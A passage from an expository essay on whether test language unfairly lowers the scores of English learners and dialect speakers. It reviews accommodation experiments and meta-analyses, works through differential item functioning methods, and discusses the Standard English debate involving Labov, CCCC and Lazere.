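Noble and colleagues detected no effect from the changes to language alone. However, if half of the learners saw each version of a question, a change would have had to raise their success rate by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Rewording could easily have helped by three or four points on many of these questions without the study detecting it.

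### The averages

Single experiments are often too small to settle the matter, so several teams have averaged the results of many studies in meta-analyses. *Accommodations for English Language Learners Taking Large-Scale Assessments* (Kieffer and colleagues, 2009) was the first large one. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020) is the newest of the four below. It also summarises the earlier ones, including *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners* (Li and Suen, 2012) and one by Pennock-Roman and Rivera (2011).

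| Meta-analysis | Studies | Estimates | Main result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieffer and colleagues | 11 | 38 | 0.04 overall |
| Pennock-Roman and Rivera | 14 | 50 | depends on type of help and time allowed |
| Li and Suen | 19 | 85 | 0.157 overall |
| Rios and colleagues | 26 | 95 | 0.16 overall |

These averages cover every kind of accommodation. Sato and colleagues report that Kieffer and colleagues' figure for rewording alone was 0.03. The close match between the last two rows is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Rios and colleagues started from the studies in the earlier meta-analyses and added newer ones.

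Rios and colleagues compared learners who got help with learners who didn't, so their overall figures, including the 0.16, are gains for learners only and not differential boosts. The last section's rough estimates put California's gaps at about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations, so 0.16 would be a little over a tenth of the gap. Learners' own gains in Los Angeles and in the WestEd trial were also about a tenth of the gaps there.

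Rios and colleagues are fairly confident that the overall average is above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.28. For particular kinds of help, their model implies average gains of about 0.05 for simplified English, 0.09 for translated tests, 0.15 for dictionaries and glossaries and 0.43 for combinations of these, but each figure is so uncertain that the true average could be zero. Half of the estimates behind these figures came from samples of fewer than 100 students. In a study with 50 students in each group, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect researchers are trying to detect.

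The average effect may also be the wrong measure, because about nine-tenths of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Gains were 0.40 standard deviations lower in maths and science than in reading and history, and 0.36 higher when the same students took both versions than when different students took each version. Both differences are more than twice the average effect.

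The evidence that glossaries help English learners is mixed. They were the only kind of help with a reliable effect in Kieffer and colleagues' analysis (0.18), and Pennock-Roman and Rivera found a larger effect (0.29) for glossaries that pop up on a computer screen, though from only two estimates. In an earlier experiment with pop-up glossaries, the students who had them also got extra time, a small and unfamiliar room, and one question at a time on the screen, so it was unclear which of these had helped. Cohen and colleagues then tested pop-up glossaries on their own by adding them at random to unscored questions in a real state test. The glossaries raised seventh-grade learners' scores in English, but slightly lowered learners' scores in maths in both third and seventh grade. Stopping to look up a word takes attention away from the problem, and young children may not have enough attention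 for both.

*Evidence Base on Assessment Accommodations for English Learners*, a brief from the National Center on Educational Outcomes at the University of Minnesota, is more favourable to rewording. It covers 11 studies from 2010 to 2018. Of the four that tested simplified English, two found that all learners improved and two found mixed results or no effect. The brief still places simplified English, along with Spanish translation, among the accommodations with the strongest evidence. Since only two of the four studies found a clear benefit, that placement mostly reflects how weak the evidence is for the other accommodations.

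### Tests in the student's own language

A simplified test still requires students to understand English. Translating the test removes more of that obstacle, at least for students who read or understand the other language well, and some of the largest effects come from translation.

Robinson (2011), in *The effects of test translation on young English learners' mathematics performance*, used data on a nationally representative sample of American children in kindergarten and first grade. Those who scored below a cut-off on an English screening test took their maths test in Spanish, and those above it took it in English. Children just below and just above the cut-off knew almost the same amount of English, so a sudden jump in maths scores there must come mainly from the language of the maths test. This regression discontinuity design comes close to a random experiment, but only for children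 near the cut-off. Those tested in Spanish scored more than 0.85 standard deviations higher, over five times the average in the meta-analyses.

These children also knew almost enough English to take the test in English, so children who knew less would presumably have lost even more.

This may not hold for older students. A five-year-old who learned to count at home in Spanish may know the numbers only in Spanish, but a fourteen-year-old who has had years of maths lessons in English may never have met the Spanish for "slope" or "common denominator", so a translated test could be harder for her. That would explain why, in the studies Tindal reviews, Spanish versions helped a good deal in some cases and not in others. Solano-Flores and Trumbull's science questions also gave mixed results.

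Some older students do score much lower in English, though. Hu and Blundell (2024), in *Comparing Mathematics Performance in Two Languages*, gave parallel maths tests in English and Chinese to 40 Chinese students in the last two years at a girls' school in Auckland. On average, the students were at a 15% disadvantage in English. The study covered one school and had no comparison group, so a difference in difficulty between the two tests could account for some of that. But a loss of about that size would not be surprising if the students had already learned much of their maths in Chinese.

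One experiment in NCEO's review offered a Spanish version of a question only to learners who had got the English version wrong. Scores went up, but anyone who gets a second try at a question will sometimes get it right. To isolate the effect of Spanish, the researchers would also have needed to give some learners a second try in English.

### The wrong help for the wrong student

Defenders of accommodations reasonably reply that a small average gain can hide a large benefit for a minority of learners. Suppose a fifth of learners know little English and gain 0.57 standard deviations from accommodations, while the rest gain 0.05. The average gain is then 0.2 × 0.57 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.154, almost exactly what Li and Suen found.

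The shares and the 0.05 are invented, but the 0.57 is Li and Suen's estimate for learners with low English proficiency. They found that only proficiency reliably predicted how much a study's students gained. A newer analysis by Rios and colleagues, which included more studies, estimated that learners with low proficiency gained 0.23 more than others, but the plausible range ran from 0.30 less to 0.77 more. Only four of the 24 studies in that comparison had looked separately at students with low proficiency, so the newer analysis neither confirms the pattern nor counts for much against it.

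For rewording, the pattern may be reversed. Cohen and colleagues note that in Pennock-Roman and Rivera's analysis, simplified English was more helpful to learners who were close to fluent. NCEO reports that Spanish translations most helped those with the least English. Both findings make sense. A girl who arrived from Mexico last month will not understand "Rosa took a sample" much better than "A sample was taken", but she may well be able to do the problem in Spanish. A classmate who has been learning English for five years can still misread a long sentence, and might gain nothing from a translation. Giving both students the same help and averaging their results would understate how much either kind of help can do.

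Schools seldom have much guidance on which students should get which accommodations. Rios and colleagues reviewed the manuals of 29 American testing programmes in 2018 and found that only five recommended accommodations according to students' level of English. The most common accommodations in maths were flexible timing, bilingual word lists and having the directions or questions read aloud in English. Only Kentucky offered simplified English on its maths test. Researchers had mostly studied accommodations that students were not getting, and had done little work on the common ones.

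Still, the matching argument is only a partial explanation. The WestEd trial left out beginners, so it tested rewording on roughly the students who should benefit from it, and it used questions chosen to suit rewording. Even so, rewording closed at most a tenth of the gap.

### Language as a cause

TIE, a publication for international schools, concludes from Kieffer and colleagues' results that learners may be behind largely because they lack knowledge of the subject, which accommodations cannot make up for. According to NCEO, if a learner takes a maths test in simplified English and still scores badly, the accommodation may have worked as intended and shown that she doesn't know the maths.

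The experiments suggest that passive verbs, long sentences and uncommon words don't cause most of the gap in maths, at least for learners beyond the beginner stage. If they did, removing them should have closed much more of it. Limited English may still be an important cause. Rewording may leave much of the language obstacle in place, as it would for a child who doesn't know the word "hose", and limited English may also have kept learners from learning the maths.

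Consider two invented schools, each with a gap of ten points between learners and their classmates.

| Source of the gap | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty and other causes unrelated to English | 9 | 2 |
| Maths not learned because lessons were in English | 0 | 5 |
| Test language that rewording removes | 1 | 1 |
| Test language that rewording leaves | 0 | 2 |
| Total gap | 10 | 10 |

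An experiment with reworded questions would show a one-point boost in both schools, even though English accounts for one point of the gap in School A and eight in School B. In School B, a good translation might recover the other two points due to the language of the test, if the students could read it. Detecting the remaining five would require an experiment that changed the language of the lessons.

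## Can statistics find the questions that are unfair?

Rewording experiments are too slow for a test maker to run one for each of hundreds of questions. Test makers can more quickly check the answers students have already given on the ordinary test for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when it is harder for one group than for another among people of equal measured ability.

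If 72% of fluent students and 39% of English learners get a question right, the wording may be the reason, or the learners may know less maths. Studies of differential item functioning (DIF) therefore match students on ability, comparing learners only with fluent students who scored about the same on the whole test. If the learners still get the question wrong more often, something about it is harder for them than the rest of the test.

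### One question, worked through

Suppose 3,000 students take a maths test and we want to check one word problem. We divide the students into a low and a high band by total score. (Real analyses often use ten bands.)

| Total score | Group | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fluent students | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Low | English learners | 150 | 450 | 25% |
| High | Fluent students | 1,360 | 340 | 80% |
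| High | English learners | 200 | 100 | 67% |

Overall, 72% of fluent students and 39% of learners got the question right. If learners had done as well as fluent students in the same band, 53% of them would have got it right. So about 14 points of the 33-point gap are particular to this question, and the other 19 reflect learners' lower scores on the test as a whole.

The Mantel-Haenszel method expresses the difference as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the low band they are 160/240 for fluent students and 150/450 for learners, so fluent students' odds are twice as high. They are twice as high in the high band too. In real data the bands rarely agree so neatly, and the method combines them with this formula:

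α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

For each band, A and B are the numbers of fluent students who got the question right and wrong, C and D are the same for learners, and N is everyone in the band. Here that gives

α = (160 × 450 / 1,000 + 1,360 × 100 / 2,000) / (240 × 150 / 1,000 + 340 × 200 / 2,000) = 140 / 70 = 2

An α of 1 would mean no DIF. Test makers usually convert α to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −1.63 here. The minus sign means the question is harder for learners. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes a convention for judging the size of DIF. DIF smaller than 1 in either direction is negligible, and DIF of 1.5 or more is large, as long as the sample is big enough to show that the true size is above 1. Our question's DIF would count as large.

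Logistic regression is the other common method. It uses each student's ability directly instead of sorting students into bands:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂G + β₃(A × G)

P is the chance of a right answer, A is now the student's ability (usually the total score), and G is 1 for a learner and 0 for a fluent student. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the question has no DIF. In our example, A is 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band. β₂ is then −0.69, the logarithm of one half, and β₃ is zero because the odds ratio is the same in both bands.

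The product term matters when the disadvantage changes with ability. Hard wording may make no difference to a learner who could not have done the maths anyway, but may cause a stronger learner to lose the mark. If a question favoured learners in one ability band and fluent students in the other, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio could come out near 1, but β₃ would differ from zero.

Different methods can give different estimates of how serious DIF is, so any count of a test's "unfair questions" depends on the method and the cut-off. Ilich (2013), in *Differential Item Functioning (DIF) among Spanish-Speaking English Language Learners (ELLs)*, applied two methods to a state's fifth-grade science tests, with 10,256 students in one year and 13,571 in the next. Half of the students were Spanish-speaking English learners. The methods agreed on which questions favoured which group, but every effect was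 negligible under logistic regression, while SIBTest, another matching method, flagged questions with DIF ranging from low to high.

### Wording and diagrams in Massachusetts

Detecting DIF in a question does not explain what causes it. In *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners*, Martiniello (2009) examined whether questions with harder language tended to have more DIF on the Massachusetts fourth-grade maths test. The data covered 68,839 children who took the test in spring 2003, including 3,179 English learners. Martiniello excluded former English learners and children who took the test in Spanish.

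The analysis covered 34 questions that graders marked either right or wrong. Martiniello used an item response model to estimate each question's difficulty for learners and for other students, with the rest of the test as the measure of ability. The difference between the two difficulties was the question's DIF. Ten specialists in literacy, linguistics and bilingual education then rated the grammar and vocabulary of every question. They ignored mathematical terms, because knowing those is part of what the test measures. Linguists also analysed each question's clauses and phrases, and Martiniello combined the ratings and this analysis into one score for linguistic complexity.

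Questions with more complex language tended to be harder for English learners than for classmates with the same overall score. The correlation between complexity and this difference in difficulty, called differential item functioning (DIF), was 0.58, so complexity alone statistically accounted for about a third of the variation in DIF.

Martiniello (2008), in *Language and the Performance of English-Language Learners in Math Word Problems*, looked more closely at the questions with large DIF and interviewed Spanish-speaking children as they worked on them. Several features got in the way:

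- sentences with several clauses inside one another, and long noun phrases
- unfamiliar words, including common ones that children usually learn at home and not at school
- words with more than one meaning
- references to mainstream American culture
- line breaks that did not match the structure of the sentence

Earlier researchers had mostly counted such features one at a time, with inconsistent results. The number of passive sentences, for instance, had no significant effect in any of the tests that Martiniello reviewed. Most of those studies compared raw success rates without matching students on ability, which would make a language effect harder to isolate. Students may also be able to manage one awkward feature but not several together.

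Diagrams changed the results considerably. Martiniello separated "schematic" material, such as equations, tables and diagrams of how quantities relate, from pictures of objects. We can use the published regression to calculate the predicted DIF for each kind of question. Positive numbers mean a question is harder for learners.

| Linguistic complexity | Without schematic material | With schematic material |
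|---|---|---|
| 5 (the simplest on the test) | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 8 (about average) | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| 11 (well above average) | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The diagram makes almost no difference for simply worded questions, but it removes nearly all of the disadvantage for complex ones. Under the simplest item response model, a DIF of 0.60 would reduce a learner's chance of a right answer from 50% to about 35%. Martiniello reports that one standard deviation of extra complexity has an effect of 0.22 without schematic material and 0.13 with it, although the published coefficients imply about 0.08 for the second figure.

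Interviews with 24 learners support this explanation. When they could not follow the text, they often worked out the task from an equation or diagram, but seldom from a picture of an object. The statistical evidence against pictures is weaker, because only six of the 34 questions had pictures without anything schematic. That evidence could still be consistent with the science experiment in which pictures beside the answer choices helped learners. A picture of a rubber hose shows a child what "hose" means, but a picture of the objects in a word problem may not show her what to do with the numbers.

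Complexity and schematic material together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in DIF. This strong association held when Martiniello measured DIF by another method, but it doesn't prove that the language caused the DIF. Questions on data and probability, which were the wordiest, tended to be harder for learners, while questions on patterns and algebra, which had more diagrams, tended to favour them. When Martiniello took language and diagrams into account, topic no longer had a significant effect. But with only 34 questions, and topics so closely tied to wording, the analysis could easily miss a real difference in what schools had taught learners.

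### What 42,180 questions add

Maeda and Lu used a far larger collection of 42,180 English and maths questions written for state tests in grades 3 to 11. Students in 20 American states and territories had tried out the questions between 2013 and 2023. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its wording alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen.

R-squared is the share of the variation in DIF that the predictions accounted for. It ranged from .04 for the comparison between Native American and white students to .32 for the one between girls and boys. For the comparison between English learners and other students, it was only .08.

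The figure for learners is low because the written text of these questions contained less information that the model could use to predict DIF. There was plenty of DIF to predict, since this pair of groups had the widest spread of the eight. Chance isn't the main reason either. Based on the published averages, sampling error accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in learners' DIF, compared with over a quarter for girls and boys.

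One reason may be that the model was given no images, graphs or reading passages. It therefore lacked the kind of diagrams that mattered so much in Massachusetts, and 37% of the questions came with a passage. The question writers had also followed fairness guidelines, which may have removed some of the worst wording beforehand. Martiniello's two-thirds is not directly comparable with .08, because it measures how well a formula fitted the same 34 questions used to produce it, and predicting results for new questions is much harder.

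Maeda and Lu then estimated which words contributed most to the predictions. The words linked to DIF against English learners included "round", "mean", "read", "sentence", "word" and "meaning". Many of these come from the subject being tested. A question about the meaning of a word belongs on an English test, and removing it because learners find it hard would leave out part of what the test is meant to measure.

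The results for girls and boys show how this happens. Questions with words such as "narrator" and "summarize" tended to favour girls. If girls tend to be better at writing and boys at other parts of an English test, girls will tend to do better on the writing questions than boys with the same total score, and worse on the rest. The writing questions may then show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. Something similar can happen when learners have had less teaching in one topic. Ilich suspected this in the science tests because the results for groups of related questions suggested that learners had not had enough opportunity to learn some of the content.

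"Round" and "mean" are harder to judge. Rounding and averages are maths topics, but a learner may know "round" only as a shape and "mean" only as "unkind". The statistics don't distinguish between a child who has never learned to round numbers and one who has learned it under another name. They also don't show that changing the flagged word would help, since the word may be common in the kind of question that learners find hard.

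Test makers therefore ask people to review the flagged questions, but the reviewers can be wrong too. *Language, Dialect, and Register* (Solano-Flores, 2006) reports that the wording problems teachers expected often differed from those that appeared when their own students read the questions aloud.

### A language burden that matching hides

The main weakness of DIF analysis is how it matches test-takers by ability. Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers usually estimate it from scores on the same test, which the test's language has already affected.

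Ana, the learner in the earlier 40-question example, scored 28 because she misread some of the word problems. Ben is just as good at maths but reads English easily, and he scored 32. We would want to compare Ana with Ben to measure how many points she lost because of language. But a DIF analysis matches her with Carla, a fluent reader who is weaker at maths and also scored 28.

| | Ana | Ben (same skill) | Carla (same score) |
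|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations right | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Word problems right | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Compared with Ben, Ana scores 20 percentage points lower on word problems and the same on calculations. Compared with Carla, she seems to be 10 points worse on word problems and 10 points better on calculations. The analysis identifies the right questions but underestimates Ana's disadvantage by half. It also makes the calculations look biased in favour of learners, although Ana has no advantage on them.

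Martiniello's method also measures ability using the test's own questions, so DIF must average about zero across them, and a question that disadvantages learners makes the others seem to favour them. For this reason, Martiniello did not treat the simply worded questions as biased against fluent students.

Suppose instead that every question on the test had difficult wording, and Ana lost the same four marks evenly across all 40. She would get 70% of the calculations and 70% of the word problems right, like Carla. None of the questions would show DIF, although language would have lowered Ana's score just as much.

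In the simplest item response model, a student's chance of a right answer depends only on b − θ, the question's difficulty minus the student's ability. If language makes every question harder for learners by the same amount c, this difference becomes b + c − θ, which equals b − (θ − c). A learner of ability θ therefore has the same chance of answering each question correctly as a fluent student of ability θ − c. Collecting more answers can't distinguish the language burden from lower ability, because both predict the same results.

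If the language burden varies between questions, DIF shows only how far each question's burden is from the average. Suppose language makes half the questions 0.5 harder for learners and the rest 0.9 harder. The average is 0.7, so DIF will be about −0.2 for the first half and +0.2 for the second. The first half will seem to favour learners, even though language makes those questions harder for them too.

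Researchers can remove questions with large DIF from the total score and match the students again, as Martiniello did with three questions in one check on the Massachusetts results. This works well when only a few questions are bad, but if every question has the same fault, there are no sound ones left to match on. Matching on a separate measure with little English in it, such as bare calculations, could reveal a language burden that all the questions share, but researchers would have to assume that students who calculate equally well are also equally good at setting up problems. An experiment that rewords the whole test avoids this assumption because it doesn't need to match learners with fluent students.

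A newer study of Massachusetts high-school tests, Rowe's *Examining the Effects of Linguistic Complexity on Emergent Bilinguals’ Academic Content Performance*, points to a burden of this kind. Rowe added measures of language complexity to DIF models for one maths and one biology test. After accounting for complexity, the models showed that questions tended to be easier for learners than for proficient students. Rowe takes this as a sign that the tests underestimate learners' abilities, even on simply worded questions. This conclusion depends on measuring complexity well, and Rowe's raters had trouble counting some grammatical features consistently.

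### When learners are not alike

DIF can also disappear because English learners are a mixed group. At the time of the Massachusetts study, about 80% of American learners spoke Spanish, and the rest spoke some 460 other languages.

A science question might use "velocity" instead of "speed". "Velocity" is usually the harder word for learners, but a Spanish speaker may recognise it from *velocidad*. Suppose the question is 3 points easier for Spanish-speaking learners than for fluent students with the same scores, and 12 points harder for other learners. If four-fifths of the learners speak Spanish, the average effect is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0. The question would pass a DIF check even though it put a fifth of the learners at a serious disadvantage.

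Researchers can check smaller groups separately. Rowe compared proficient students with recent learners, long-term learners, Spanish speakers and speakers of other languages, and found that the questions showing DIF varied by group. But smaller groups give less precise estimates, and a DIF analysis needs hundreds of students in each group, which is more than a state will ever have for most of the 460 languages.

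### The same student in two languages

Solano-Flores and several colleagues instead give the same students the same questions in two languages, or in two dialects of one language, and measure how much the results vary. Each learner serves as her own comparison, so the researchers don't need to match learners with fluent students.

Their method is generalizability theory. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes it as a way to "disentangle multiple sources of error". It divides the variation in scores among the students, the questions, the languages, the graders and the combinations of these. The important combination here is student, question and language. In this invented example, two students answer two questions, each marked out of 4.

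| | Question 1, English | Question 1, Mandarin | Question 2, English | Question 2, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Jun | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Mei and Jun both average 3, as do the two questions and the two languages, so comparing averages would show no difference. But if a teacher used only question 1, Mei would look better in English and Jun would look better in Mandarin.

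The small science study by Solano-Flores and Trumbull found a good deal of this kind of variation.

| Source of variation in scores | Mandarin speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Some students do better overall | 16% | 6% |
| Some questions are harder for everyone | 25% | 29% |
| One language is harder on average | 0% | 0% |
| Some students do better on particular questions, in both languages | 4% | 24% |
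| Some students do better on particular questions in one language | 42% | 13% |
| Graders and everything else | 13% | 27% |

Only the first row is what a teacher wants from a test that ranks students. Solano-Flores and Trumbull summarise how well the scores do this with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, much like reliability:

coefficient = student variation / (student variation + error)

The error includes everything that changes how students compare with one another, and averaging scores over more questions, languages or graders shrinks each source of error. With three questions in two languages, the 42% for Mandarin speakers is divided by six, which leaves 7. The coefficient was 0.62 for Mandarin speakers and 0.33 for Spanish speakers, so three questions were far too few, especially for Spanish speakers.

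We can use the same percentages to compare other designs. If we assume two graders per answer, which closely reproduces the published coefficients, six different questions in a single language would give a coefficient of about 0.63 for Mandarin speakers and 0.40 for Spanish speakers. By these estimates, asking more questions works at least as well as repeating the same ones in another language. That would not be true if some children did better in one language on nearly every question, as many of the kindergarteners tested in Spanish probably would have. The science study found no such students, but it had only 44 students in total.

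Solano-Flores and colleagues later ran larger studies but found no simple rule for which language to test in. According to Solano-Flores, some groups of Haitian Creole speakers might get the most dependable scores from a test in English, and others from one in Creole. The pattern was similar for Spanish speakers. Among other remedies, Solano-Flores suggests making tests long enough to give learners dependable scores, even if other students would need fewer questions.

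The studies also compared dialects. One group of Creole-speaking fourth and fifth graders took questions from the national maths test in Standard English and in a professional translation into standard Creole. Another group took them in standard Creole and in a version teachers had written in the Creole of the students' community. Changing the dialect produced as much variation by student and question as changing the language. Solano-Flores concludes that dialect can matter as much as language when schools test English learners.

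A translation can change more than the dialect, though. One question gives a dinosaur's length as 80 feet, "rounded to the nearest 10 feet", and asks what the actual length could have been, other than 80 feet. When teachers in two cities translated this into Spanish, one team kept the everyday phrasing, while the other used the more formal *a la decena más próxima*, "to the nearest ten", which requires the child to know the term *decena*. The first team also left out "other than 80 feet", so a child might reasonably answer 80. If a student does better on one version than the other, the reason may be the local Spanish, the mathematical term or the missing condition.

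It is also unclear how much of this variation comes from language. Children often give different answers to an identically worded question the second time they see it, because they guess, lose concentration or notice something new. In these studies, students who saw a question in another language or dialect were also attempting it again, so ordinary inconsistency could look like an effect of language. It could even explain why switching between two kinds of Creole produced as much variation as switching between Creole and English. Giving some students the same version twice would show how much variation remains when the language doesn't change.

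## When is Standard English part of what a test should measure?

Experiments and DIF analyses can show that a test's language lowers some students' scores, but they can't show whether it should. People who call a language penalty unfair usually rely on this argument:

1. A score should reflect only the construct.
2. Standard English is outside the construct.
3. Marks that a student loses because of Standard English therefore make the score less valid.

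The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise is an ideal that no test fully meets, as Messick acknowledged, but few people object to it as an aim. The second premise is true of some tests and false of others, and most disputes are about it. It also covers two abilities, understanding questions in Standard English and writing answers in it, and a test may need only one of them.

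### Four tests

Arithmetic is the simplest case. If a teacher wants to know whether a child can work out the bill for five lunches, Standard English isn't part of what the test should measure, and a correct answer such as "He need nine dollar" deserves full marks. A word problem also tests whether the child can turn a situation into a calculation. The child has to understand the language of the problem, but that language could just as well be Spanish or African American English. A few expressions, such as "at least" and "fewer than", are arguably part of the maths itself.

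A science explanation is harder. Suppose a test asks why a puddle disappears on a warm day, and three students write these (invented) answers.

| Answer | Standard English? | Explains the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat gives the water's particles enough energy to escape into the air. | Yes | Yes |
| Sun heat the water, so the tiny bits get more energy and they go off in air. | No | Yes |
| The puddle evaporated due to the process of evaporation. | Yes | No |

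A grader who is measuring science should prefer the second answer to the third. If the course taught the word "evaporate", using it is part of the science being tested, and the second student should lose a mark for leaving it out. The missing "-s" on "heat" should not affect the science score, because it has nothing to do with science.

Grammar can show the order of events in a history essay. "When the king called parliament, he lost the war" suggests that the defeat came afterwards, while "he had lost the war" puts the defeat first. If the essay argues that defeat forced the king to call parliament, the grader needs to know which the student means. The test should therefore measure whether students can make the order of events clear, but not whether they use the standard verb form, because a writer of African American English can put the defeat first with "he had done lost the war". Historians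 also read documents, many of them in formal English, so a history test may reasonably require more reading than an arithmetic test does.

For a test of Standard written English, the second premise is false. A student who writes "she walk" has not met the test's requirements, even if the sentence follows the rules of her own variety. But many tests have vaguer titles, such as "writing", which could mean command of Standard English, the ability to organise an argument, or both. Unless the test maker specifies which, we can't tell whether deducting a mark for "she walk" is fair.

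### Is academic language part of the subject?

Most of the rewording experiments treated long sentences, passive verbs and abstract nouns as obstacles to a subject. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa (2015), in *Construct Relevant or Irrelevant?*, argue that such language is often part of the subject. They draw on systemic functional linguistics, which treats grammar as a set of tools for making particular kinds of meaning. One of their examples is nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun, as when "erode" becomes "erosion". The noun lets scientists treat the process as a thing, measure it and relate it to other processes, as in "erosion increases with rainfall". A student who can't follow that sentence may be missing some science as well as some English.

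If Avenia-Tapper and Llosa are right, complex language that causes DIF may still belong in the test, and removing it could do harm. They imagine test makers dropping a question on the life cycle of frogs because city children, who have spent less time around ponds, find it harder. The score gap would narrow, but teachers might then spend less time on frogs, which would hurt the city children most.

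Researchers who linked DIF to complex language usually checked whether the difficult words belonged to the subject, as Martiniello did by leaving out mathematical terms. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa point out that these researchers reported no such systematic check for grammar. They propose comparing a test's language with the language students meet when they learn the subject, and they tried this for science by gathering earlier studies of science lessons and textbooks.

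| Found in science lessons and textbooks | Not documented there |
|---|---|
| Passive verbs | Perfect tenses ("had bought") |
| Relative clauses | Compound sentences |
| Long noun phrases | Questions that don't start with a question word |
| Nominalisations | Slang and references to American holidays |

In their view, the features in the left-hand column may belong in a science test, while those in the right-hand column are probably irrelevant. The left-hand column includes several features that Abedi and Lord removed from maths questions in Los Angeles. Maths and history would each need their own survey, since in history the past perfect ("had lost") can matter a good deal.

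The two sides also explain the gap in scores differently. Abedi, whom Avenia-Tapper and Llosa quote, argued in 2007 that because there is no evidence that English learners are less able to learn, "linguistic and cultural biases may mainly be responsible" for their lower scores. That doesn't follow, because equally able children may have learned less from lessons in a language they only half understood. Kieffer and colleagues suspected instead that learners struggled mainly with the academic language that the subject itself requires.

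Avenia-Tapper and Llosa's approach could excuse needless complexity, since a test that matches a badly written textbook is badly written too. Their evidence shows that certain features are common in science lessons, which doesn't establish their conclusion that the features are necessary. They answer that we don't treat technical vocabulary as irrelevant merely because a student could express the idea in other words. This argument works well for "erosion", which science teachers deliberately teach and expect students to use, but less well for passive verbs. "A new substance is formed" and "a new substance forms" describe the same chemistry, and it would be odd to conclude that a student who understood only the second knew less chemistry.

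Avenia-Tapper and Llosa warn test makers not to use their list directly, because it mixes evidence from students of different ages. A proper list would describe each grade separately and distinguish the language students must produce from the language they only need to understand.

A more direct check is to ask what a student would still have to know if the test maker replaced the difficult wording. In the Massachusetts question about the most flexible object, "flexible" names a property that science lessons cover, so replacing it with "easy to bend" might remove something the test should measure. "Hose" only names one of the objects, so the pictures that Noble and colleagues added removed an obstacle without reducing the science students had to know.

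Tests can also contain too little academic language. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa note that American science standards include explaining and arguing from evidence. A multiple-choice test that requires neither may be easier for English learners, but it omits part of the science in the standards.

### Non-standard varieties in school

For speakers of a non-standard variety, the dispute is partly about whether their grammar is wrong at all. In the 1960s, some American psychologists held that poor Black children came to school with almost no language. Carl Bereiter's preschool programme in Illinois treated "In the tree" as an illogical answer to "Where is the squirrel?" and made children say "The squirrel is in the tree".

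The linguist William Labov studied the speech of Black children and teenagers in Harlem between 1965 and 1968 and concluded that the psychologists were wrong. His *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* describes eight-year-old Leon, who answered an adult's questions with little more than "Nope". For the next interview, the same adult brought crisps and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and used rude words. The two boys then talked so much that they interrupted each other. The first interview had measured how Leon behaved when an adult questioned him alone, but an examiner could easily have mistaken it for a measure of his language.

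Labov also quotes Larry, a fifteen-year-old who argued that nobody goes to heaven "'cause it ain't no heaven for you to go to". In Labov's account, Larry reasons that people picture God in so many colours that nobody really knows God exists. If there is no God, nobody made heaven, and you can't go to a place that doesn't exist. Larry's grammar consistently follows the rules of African American English. His argument has a gap, because not knowing that God exists is different from knowing that God doesn't, but translating it into Standard English wouldn't close the gap. A grader assessing Larry's reasoning could fairly take marks off for the gap but not for "ain't".

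College writing teachers in the United States made this view policy in April 1974, when members of their professional association, the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), voted 79 to 20 to affirm students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language". In the background statement, CCCC's *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974), a committee argued that tests should find out whether students can think, speak and write in their own dialects. If a school also needs to know whether they have mastered "edited American English", the written standard of newspapers and most books, it should test that separately. The committee suggested that English teachers look at essays from other departments to see, for example, whether a student's dialect made a geography answer unclear. CCCC reaffirmed the policy in November 2003, according to CCCC's *Language Policy Committee*.

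Critics thought this neglected what students would need later. Lazere (1991), in *Orality, Literacy, and Standard English*, objects that Labov studied young people's informal speech, which tells us little about reading and writing at college. Lazere describes academic English as the language of serious journalism, government and the professions, and argues that people need it even if they want to oppose those institutions. Lazere also cites Lisa Delpit, a Black educator who found that the inner-city Black children she taught disliked the neglect of standard forms and wanted to learn them.

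Lazere's point about the limits of Labov's evidence is fair, but Lazere's own classroom evidence is less helpful because it doesn't separate dialect from practice in reading. When Lazere's college students read James Baldwin and Malcolm X, many struggled with the long sentences and unfamiliar allusions, and the white students struggled too.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Hardly anyone in the dispute thought that schools should stop teaching Standard English. Labov wrote that everyone has a right to learn the standard language, and listed precise spelling and explicit definitions among the school skills that may be useful. Later in 1974, CCCC's parent body, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 1974), passed its own resolution, which supported students' right to their dialects and also said that teachers must give students the chance to learn the conventions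 of edited American English.

They differed more over employers. CCCC argued that a plumber who is good at the job can be forgiven for confusing "set" and "sat", and that a programmer needs Fortran more than edited English. It said that teachers who give in to employers' prejudices about speech help those prejudices persist. It accepted that some jobs require formal writing and that students preparing for them should know this. The opposing argument is that a student who needs work next summer can't wait for employers to change their minds.

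That is a good reason to teach Standard English and test it as a subject, but not to take marks off a geography answer for nonstandard English. An employer learns very little about how well someone writes from a geography mark with a few points missing.

Employers' preferences also complicate the use of scores to predict success. Suppose employers reject good technicians because of how they speak. A test that penalises non-standard English will then be better than a test of technical skill alone at predicting who gets hired, but only because it reproduces the employers' prejudice. CCCC gives a real example of a misapplied test. One large American city was choosing telephone repairmen with a test of verbal ability designed to predict how well people would read difficult texts.

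### What American law requires

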